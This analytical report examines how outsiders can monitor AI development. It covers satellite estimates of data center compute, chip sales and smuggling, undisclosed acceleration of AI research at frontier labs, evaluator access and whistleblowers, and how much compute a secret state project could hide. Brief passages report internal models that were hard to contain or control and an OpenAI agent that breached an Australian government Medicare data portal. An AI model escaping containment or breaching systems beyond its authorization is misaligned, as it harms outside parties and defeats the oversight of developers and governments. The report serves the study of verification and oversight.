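Silence lowers the chance of a program from 10% to about 1% with the stronger monitoring, but only to about 8% with the weaker monitoring, so a government with the weaker monitoring learns little from silence. Weak signatures make silence less informative because they reduce *d*. Silence about operating reactors, which give off a lot of heat, should therefore reassure a government much more than silence about weapon design.

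Reducing false alarms would not make silence much more reassuring. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, the chance of a program would be about 87% after an alarm from the weaker system, but still about 7% if there were no alarm. Similarly, a well-documented report from an insider can be convincing even if insiders seldom come forward, but the absence of one would prove very little.

The analysts of 2002 had some reason not to be reassured by how little they had found in Iraq. But they were wrong to treat the aluminum tubes as strong evidence of a centrifuge program. The tubes would have been strong evidence only if a country without such a program was unlikely to want them, and Iraq already used the same kind in its rockets.

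Searching again and finding nothing can be more informative than a single failed search, but only if each search has a fresh chance of success. In that case, the weaker system would need to find nothing in seven or eight searches to provide as much reassurance as the stronger system does in one. But a laboratory that looks like an ordinary office in one satellite photograph will probably look like one in the next seven, and in a fast takeoff there might not be time for eight searches.

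## AI infrastructure that can be seen from outside

Large AI data centers, like operating reactors, are very hard to hide. Their chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the operator has to remove. By mid-2026 Colossus 2, a data center that SpaceX's AI division owns in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 946 megawatts of capacity for its computing equipment alone, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, an entry in a public database of AI data centers. At full load, the data center would give off nearly four times as much heat as the plutonium-producing reactor that the National Research Council considered.

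Researchers outside the companies use such signatures to estimate how much compute a site has, but they can tell much less about what the site is doing with it.

### From cooling towers to chips

Epoch AI, the research group that runs the database, usually starts with a tip. Its *Methodology* lists company announcements, news stories and social media posts among the sources of these tips. The New York Times, for instance, alerted the group to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. The researchers then searched satellite images of one county for newly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

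From above, a data center can look like a warehouse. Its cooling units, rows of backup generators and nearby electrical substation give it away. The cooling units are also the most useful for measurement, because a site can't run more chips than it can keep cool. Epoch AI used the specifications of several hundred products to work out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its size and its fans. The researchers count the units in an image and calculate:

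IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed the towers' water flow, which works out to a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

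To convert power into compute, the researchers divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. They often don't know which chips a site contains, so they infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

Public records provide a check, since American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives the number and size of the generators. Companies also disclose some figures. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

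Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If it estimates 100 megawatts, the true value should usually be between 71 and 140 megawatts. In tests against other evidence, the cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. However, the researchers had adjusted the model using some of the same data, which made the tests easier to pass.

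They can also misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might not have noticed a smaller error.

### Checking what companies say

States hid their secret weapons plants, whereas AI companies tend to publicize their data centers, sometimes before building them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements by one builder, Khazna, with images of its site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that the foundations were unfinished, and the steelwork was only nearing completion that August. According to the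 study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had also first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

Colossus, the older Memphis site of Elon Musk's AI company, is a better test of monitoring because there was a rule to check. The company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines. Photographs taken from a plane in April 2025 showed 35, and the company began removing the extra ones after public complaints. It later received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Outsiders could check compliance because the turbines stood outdoors and the permit gave a number. A limit on what the company's researchers may do with the chips would cover work that can't be seen from outside, and it would not give outsiders a number to check.

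The trained imagery analyst who did the study, and who had also worked on Epoch AI's database, is more cautious about measuring power. For Colossus, the cooling equipment suggested between 200 and 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding an unknown one, because the buildings can be too generic. Images also become less informative once construction ends, since little changes outside.

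Even so, Epoch AI has found many more sites. When its database launched, the 13 American sites in it held about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably not secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later and acknowledges that many smaller sites could add up to a significant amount.

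### Horinger and Colossus 2

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye (2026) explain the method in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

The Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The researchers ruled out the northern zone because its buildings had far fewer cooling towers, and modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times the industry average power per unit of space. In the other two zones, they found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power.

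The researchers then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what appeared to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, colored smears around the fans indicated that they were turning. This evidence indicated that three of the four buildings were operating by August. The researchers expected the fourth to open by December, partly because a local government had announced that the building had passed a completion check.

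The rest of the calculation depends on information that isn't in the images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, a figure reported for the surrounding development zone. That leaves about 170 megawatts of IT power in the three working buildings. The researchers used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips fill the racks, and assumed a four-month delay between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's own disclosures suggest that a 910C has about 76% of the computing power of an Nvidia H100. The estimated total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

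The researchers had much better information about Colossus 2 because SpaceX had to describe its data centers in the filing for its stock market listing. The filing gives the number of processors and the power of each cluster. It puts the first cluster at about 210 megawatts, which is consistent with images from September 2025 that show 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts.

| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
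|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 megawatts | 946 megawatts |
| Compute, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| IT power per 100,000 H100-equivalents | About 210 megawatts | About 85 megawatts |
| Main evidence for the type of chip | Estimates of Huawei's sales | The company's filing |

Horinger has about 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips need about two and a half times as much electricity to do the same computing. If Horinger secretly held chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, its 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents. An observer who counted every cooling tower correctly could therefore still misjudge the site's computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half.

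Even with these doubts, Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2. If the estimate for Colossus 2 is held fixed, the 90% interval for Horinger is roughly 3% to 13% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. The percentage also goes out of date quickly. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would reduce Horinger's share to about 5.5%. Horinger's fourth building would bring it back to about 7%.

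The comparison is between two sites and is weaker evidence about the two countries. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centers probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and their search may have missed others. For a similar reason, staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound.

Satellite images provided some warning of both projects. At Horinger, 20 months passed between land clearing and the first signs that a building was operating. At Colossus 2, which began with an existing building, the first cluster was ready about eight months after workers started clearing the land next door. The site's estimated capacity then doubled between early April and mid-June 2026. An observer who bought an image every three months could have missed this increase until it was over.

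### How big a site has to be to stand out

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. At that rate, 100,000 would need about 120 megawatts. With newer chips, the same amount of compute in 2026 takes about 85 megawatts at Colossus 2 and about 210 at Horinger, so an observer needs to know whose chips a site uses to estimate its compute accurately from its power consumption.

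A 100-megawatt site is conspicuous in a way that a 6-megawatt site is not. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity. That number has certainly grown, though the main figures for 2026 don't use the same threshold. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report that their research firm, SemiAnalysis, tracks more than 5,000 facilities outside China and more than 1,000 inside it, not all of them for AI. They expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, and put China at more than 24. The 99 AI data centers in Epoch AI's database have a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts, an average of about 160 megawatts each.

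Even the basic totals are uncertain. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's data center capacity differed by a factor of 15. The Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency, says no source comprehensively measures how much energy US data centers use. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that on November 27 the agency proposed an annual survey of every site of 1 megawatt or more. The agency expects about 1,400 responses and would publish only aggregate figures. The notice doesn't specify whether answering would be compulsory.

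These numbers matter because developers can link chips at several sites to work on one model. If this can be done efficiently, a rule about large training runs would have to cover many small clusters, each of which might look like any of thousands of ordinary data centers. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend focusing on the chips. They would still monitor construction, but they doubt this would reliably reveal a determined government's secret site.

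### Chips as a countable material

Unlike research or software, chips are physical objects that a monitor could count. Scher and Thiergart note that fewer than 20 fabrication plants can make them. In principle, a monitor could record each chip when it left the plant and later check that it was still where its owner said it was.

Nobody keeps a worldwide record of AI chip sales, so researchers estimate the total from company earnings, manufacturers' statements, analysts' estimates and news reports. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of most 90% intervals is roughly twice the lower end. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia, which has disclosed some of its shipments, and least confident in those for Amazon's own chips.

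A sold chip may also not be running yet. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Assuming installation takes three months, about 16 million of them would have been running by then. The other 4 million are about 50 times what Huawei has running at Horinger.

Customs records help show where the chips went. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72% of the AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The compute in newly sold chips doubles about every nine months, so a year-old count leaves out much of the current stock.

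Smuggling provides a rough test of how well outsiders can track AI chips. The United States has banned the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, with later changes to the rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

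The estimated number of smuggled chips provided only about 3% of the world's AI compute, but roughly a third of China's, and about as much as Musk's AI company had at the time. At the top of the estimate's interval, smuggled chips would have made up most of China's AI compute. An accounting gap that looks tolerable worldwide can therefore be decisive for one country.

The researchers estimated the number in two ways. They first used indictments and news investigations to add up chips that had allegedly been diverted or had gone missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two alleged schemes accounted for nearly nine-tenths of this total. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling gave an estimate of about 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the amount each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

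The two estimates agree, which is encouraging, but both have very wide intervals, and the reports behind them may describe some of the same chips. The result is also close to earlier estimates from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk. However, ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method, so the earlier estimates don't independently confirm the result.

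Most of the uncertainty about how many chips were diverted comes from the detection rate, which is also unknown for secret weapons programs. Epoch AI assumed that authorities and journalists had noticed between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a middle value of 25%. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all 300,000 alleged H100-equivalents were real, the total would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 3 million at 10%.

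Chip accounting is therefore much looser than the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. But the IAEA depends on governments opening their records and buildings to inspectors, and no government has done this for AI chips. The smuggling estimate shows how many chips have gotten past an export ban, so we can't use it to judge how well a system of serial numbers and inspections would work.

### Capacity and use

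Even a perfect count of chips would show only what their owners could do with them. The largest gap in the evidence is about how the owners use them.

Epoch AI estimates that sites use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. An image can show that a building's fans are turning, which proves that it is producing heat, but not how fast they are turning. Infrared images may give a better indication of how much heat the building produces. The Federation of American Scientists points to a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can record heat in patches as small as 3.5 meters across.

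It is harder to tell who is using the chips. SpaceX's AI division owns the chips at Colossus 2, but business announcements show that Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use them too. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from other companies, and the arrangement for a given site is often secret. Even Google and Meta, which own very large numbers of chips, don't say how many go to their leading AI teams. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 as between 1.0 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

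National totals have the same weakness. The smuggling estimate covers chips that entered China, but Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which American rules generally allow. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the U.S. government can't know how China uses compute unless providers have to identify their customers.

Knowing who the customer is would not tell an observer whether the chips are answering the public's questions, training a new model or running experiments. One site can do many such jobs at once, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training and half to serve its users, but Epoch AI learned this from reported figures and could not have learned it from images. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than the final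 training of its models.

A company could shift large amounts of compute unseen. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it had raised the share used for research from half to three-quarters, it would have added more than 400,000 H100-equivalents of research compute, over five times what Horinger has running. Customers might have noticed slower service or tighter limits, but OpenAI would not have needed new buildings, permits or chips, and satellite images of its data centers could have looked the same.

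Automated research makes the activities harder to tell apart. When AI agents write code or plan experiments for their developer, the chips are running a finished model, as they do when serving a customer. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell what chips are doing from outward measurements such as power consumption, especially if a government were trying to mislead the monitors. They think it would be more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would give them examples of known activities to compare with the measurements.

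## AI research that leaves few outward signs

A company could move its chips from serving customers to research without changing its buildings. Outsiders would find it hard to notice the move and even harder to learn what the research had achieved. New algorithms and training methods, the share of research that AI systems do, and the internal deployment of unreleased models leave almost nothing to photograph or count. Most of what the public knows about them in 2026 came from the companies, their employees, or evaluators the companies let in.

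### Work that runs on existing chips

Improving a training method means changing code. Anthropic tests each new model on a small-scale version of this work, by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Gains on full-size training runs are probably much smaller, because engineers have already optimized that code. But any gain lets the same chips do more, so an observer who counted a company's chips correctly would still underestimate what it could do.

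Anthropic has also published figures on how much of its work AI does. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thinks this estimate is also somewhat too high.

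Outsiders can't check these numbers. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited them and that they appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public. Anthropic itself says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside a company.

An AI company can do a large amount of research without outsiders seeing it. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). That is 880,000 hours of agent time, or about a century of continuous work. The public learned the size of the effort because OpenAI announced it. OpenAI could have set as many agents to work on its own training methods and announced nothing, although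 those agents would also have needed chips for their experiments.

A month later, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that it said came from "an internal frontier model" (Bello, 2026, *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*). Developers may keep more such models internal. According to the blog post *AI Isn't Just Improving*, 17 of the 25 researchers Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and AI research systems for their own use.

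### How fast the software is improving

The best current estimate of how much AI research has sped up covers only one company. Staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

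The published evidence relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

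These figures describe capability, which improves with both more compute and better software. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If METR is right, most of the acceleration presumably came from software, and software progress has sped up by more than the headline figure.

Suppose, for illustration, that compute and software used to contribute equally to progress, and that compute's contribution hasn't changed. If overall progress is now twice as fast, software's contribution must have risen from half of the old total to one and a half times the old total, so software progress is three times as fast. With METR's lowest and highest figures for overall progress, 1.3 and 3 times as fast, software progress would be 1.6 or 5 times as fast. A more direct estimate exists, but Anthropic redacted METR's figures for algorithmic progress.

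METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But researchers at Anthropic told METR they saw "signs of life" in that direction.

Outsiders would have struggled to establish the acceleration from released models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the public data also fit a single jump at the release of Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate. That explanation no longer fit once METR added Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7 times, and the additional models raised it only to 1.9. They were useful mainly because they showed that the faster pace had continued.

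### What the company said in public

In a risk report published in August, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with a private version that METR read. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was therefore defensible, but it left out how close the company thought it was to the threshold of 2.

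The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

An earlier outside review by METR (2026) examined the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the section's conclusion. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this partly on its own tests of the model.

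Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the November assessment that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The concern is reasonable, since details that would let outsiders check the rate of progress might also help competitors match it. But however careful the reviewers were, the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, as METR acknowledges.

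METR's access also had limits that it didn't choose. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and improving capabilities. METR took no payment, but it needs companies to invite it back and says that criticizing redactions could affect its future access.

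### Testing research judgment from outside

Researchers can test a released model without the company's permission. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well 20 models choose experiments and interpret the results, an ability they call experimental research taste. This ability directly affects software progress, because a researcher who chooses better experiments learns more from the same chips.

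TasteVal has eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test acts as the researcher and describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, which is the same in every run, writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the result. The model then proposes its next experiment. The run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall, whichever comes first. Because the model never writes the code, its programming skill doesn't affect its score.

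Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. They compared how much chip time the expert and the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert used 40 hours of chip time and the model used 20, the model would score 2. The highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

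The scores of leading models have doubled about every three months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model from AI Futures, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive.

The same runs show no acceleration if one ignores chip time and measures only the quality of each model's final result. By that measure, performance relative to the experts has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models now reach an expert's result much sooner, but their final results are improving at the same pace as before. Which trend matters more depends on how far chip time limits research.

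TasteVal also leaves out parts of research that may be harder to automate, such as choosing the problem and doing work where feedback is slow or results are hard to check. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents most outsiders from examining them. The test measures what released models can do, so it can't show how much research a company has handed over to AI or how good its unreleased models are.

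On November 30, the UK government's AI Security Institute warned in its *Technical primer* that faster AI research could outpace people's ability to measure what the resulting systems can do.

### What employees and journalists have revealed

When outsiders can't test a model, the public depends largely on people who have used it for information about it. On November 24 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. It said the companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others said training should stop.

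Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. If companies withhold more models for safety reasons, tests of public models will reveal less about what the companies have.

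Reporting on how AI companies are trying to build self-improving AI is still unusual. In October, TIME covered one such report in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) and described it as "a rare look".

Some employees have left AI companies and spoken under their own names, which scientists at Biopreparat could not safely do. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

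Outsiders could tell from these resignations that well-informed people were alarmed, but the resignations gave them little to measure. Mowshowitz argues that METR's findings should not have surprised people, because insiders had been saying similar things for months. Yet the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Warnings are easy to discount when they come without evidence that others can check, as the CIA found with its reports on Soviet biological weapons.

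An employee who shares evidence takes a greater risk. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job.

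OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared. The three researchers also wrote that they feared the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because other employees may be unsure what they are allowed to tell an evaluator.

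### Three months to learn of a breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

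This incident had a victim outside the company, a national government with its own security services, yet at least two months passed. That is longer than the shortest waiting period Amodei recommends and more than four times as long as Anthropic's own. On TasteVal's recent trend, models become twice as efficient at choosing experiments within three months.

Part of such a delay may occur before the developer itself understands what its agents have done, and a rule requiring prompt reporting would shorten only the rest. If an agent improved a training method inside the company, there would be no outside victim to complain, so the public might never hear about it.

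### What the law requires

Bello describes how governments have limited their own view of AI development. In 2025 the United States revoked an order that required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computation. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempted unreleased systems, which an earlier draft had covered. The European Union presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. That threshold gradually becomes less effective as software progress lets developers reach the same capability with fewer operations.

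California comes closer to covering internal deployment. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to summarize for the state any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

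These reports go to state officials and are exempt from public records requests. They cover catastrophic risk, and the law does not require them to include how much research AI is doing or how fast the software is improving. The law defines a critical incident mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so a breach like the one in Australia might not qualify.

The same act bars developers from retaliating against some employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who noticed that research was speeding up might not be covered, and might have no violation to report. California's general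 whistleblower law covers other staff only when they suspect that someone has broken a law. The EU's AI Act similarly extends the union's whistleblower protections only to people who report breaches of that act.

Much of what companies disclose is therefore voluntary. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits Anthropic with revealing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. OpenAI said in September that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems "are driving research progress, inside of frontier labs" (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). Chan and Huamani's (2026) Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reports that details about AI and its risks in the United States have come mainly from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police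 themselves.

### If a developer or a state chose secrecy

The table lists the main sources, starting with those the developer controls most. The last two columns are judgments about what would probably happen, since no leading developer has yet tried to hide everything.

| Source | Who controls what outsiders learn | If a developer chose secrecy | If a state imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcements and voluntary reports | The company | They would stop | They would stop |
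| Evaluators the company invites | The company, through access and redactions | They would lose access but could say so | They might have to keep quiet about losing it |
| Reports the law requires | Lawmakers choose the topics, and the company supplies the facts | They would continue, but might be incomplete or false | The state could waive them or keep them secret |
| Employees, and journalists they talk to | The employees, who risk their jobs | Fewer would talk | Fewer still, if they could go to prison |
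| Former employees | The former employees, within the confidentiality agreements they signed | They could still talk, but their knowledge would go out of date | They could also face prosecution |
| Tests of released models | The testers | They would continue until the company stopped releasing models | The state could forbid releases |

The most independent sources also have the least information. Jaffe and Sherburn can publish what they like about released models, but they can't see what happens inside a company. METR saw a great deal at Anthropic but could not publish most of the evidence that mattered.

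When a developer discloses regularly, outsiders can notice if it stops, which they can't do with a developer that has never disclosed anything. If Anthropic stopped publishing risk reports or inviting METR, it might have commercial or legal reasons, but the change would give a government grounds to ask. Mowshowitz already wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report.

Employees are the hardest source of information for a company to shut off completely, but automation could reduce their number. Today hundreds of people at a leading developer can tell whether its research has sped up. If AI systems did most of the work, a company could limit that knowledge to a small group, which could shrink as the research accelerated.

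Whistleblower laws are also written for cases in which an employee tells the government what a company is hiding from it. If the government were running the project, or had ordered the secrecy, the employee would be reporting it to the people responsible. Other countries would then have to rely on espionage, defectors and what they could infer from chips and data centers.

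## Estimates and trials: how much could stay hidden

To hide an AI project from its rivals, a government would need chips that they did not know about. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, has estimated how many such chips China could get. The estimate is part of a plan for a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China, so it rests on modeling and judgment. Most of the equipment for checking compliance with such an agreement is still at the design stage.

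### What could escape a deal with China

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what its authors think should happen rather than what they expect. In this scenario, which they call Plan A, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime with China the "linchpin" of the plan. Each country would regulate its own companies and be able to check what the other was doing. The authors give this or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo.

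A state that expected such a deal could start setting chips aside beforehand. The project estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year early could gather between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its part of the plan competently. A reader quotes it from the project's analysis in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*.

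In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million. That is 0.25% of the total, or 0.5% of the half used for AI research and development. The analysis's median estimate is higher, about 1.5 million, but it does not yet account for the chance that someone finds the project after it has collected its chips.

Half a million H100-equivalents would be a lot of computing power in 2026, about a third of the estimated capacity of Colossus 2 in late November and six times what Huawei has running at Horinger. That much capacity would need about 425 megawatts with chips like those at Colossus 2, though chips in 2029 will presumably need less.

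The quantity is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. But the world had far fewer chips then, so this was about 3% of the total, more than twice the top of the project's range. The comparison is rough because the smugglers had about three years rather than one. Even so, the project seems to assume that controls under a deal would work considerably better than export controls have.

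Kokotajlo says about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that governments could declare. The remaining 1% falls within the range estimated for a secret project, but both figures come from the same group, so neither confirms the other.

A lot also depends on the word "unambiguous". Rivals might strongly suspect a secret project without being certain, and they would have to decide whether to act, as at Al Kibar.

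### Why the authors think this is too little

The authors expect a secret project of this size to fall far behind because they see compute as a key driver of progress. In *Plan A*, a list of open research questions, Larsen (2026) gives the group's best guess that a developer with a tenth of the compute would take about six times as long to get through a takeoff, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

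The calculation behind this guess starts with a developer that divides its compute among experiments, AI systems that act as researchers, and the training of new models. It then cuts the compute for each to a tenth. The developer keeps the models it has already trained, so it does not immediately lose any ability. But it benefits from a better training method only when it uses that method to train a model, and it can now do only a tenth as much training.

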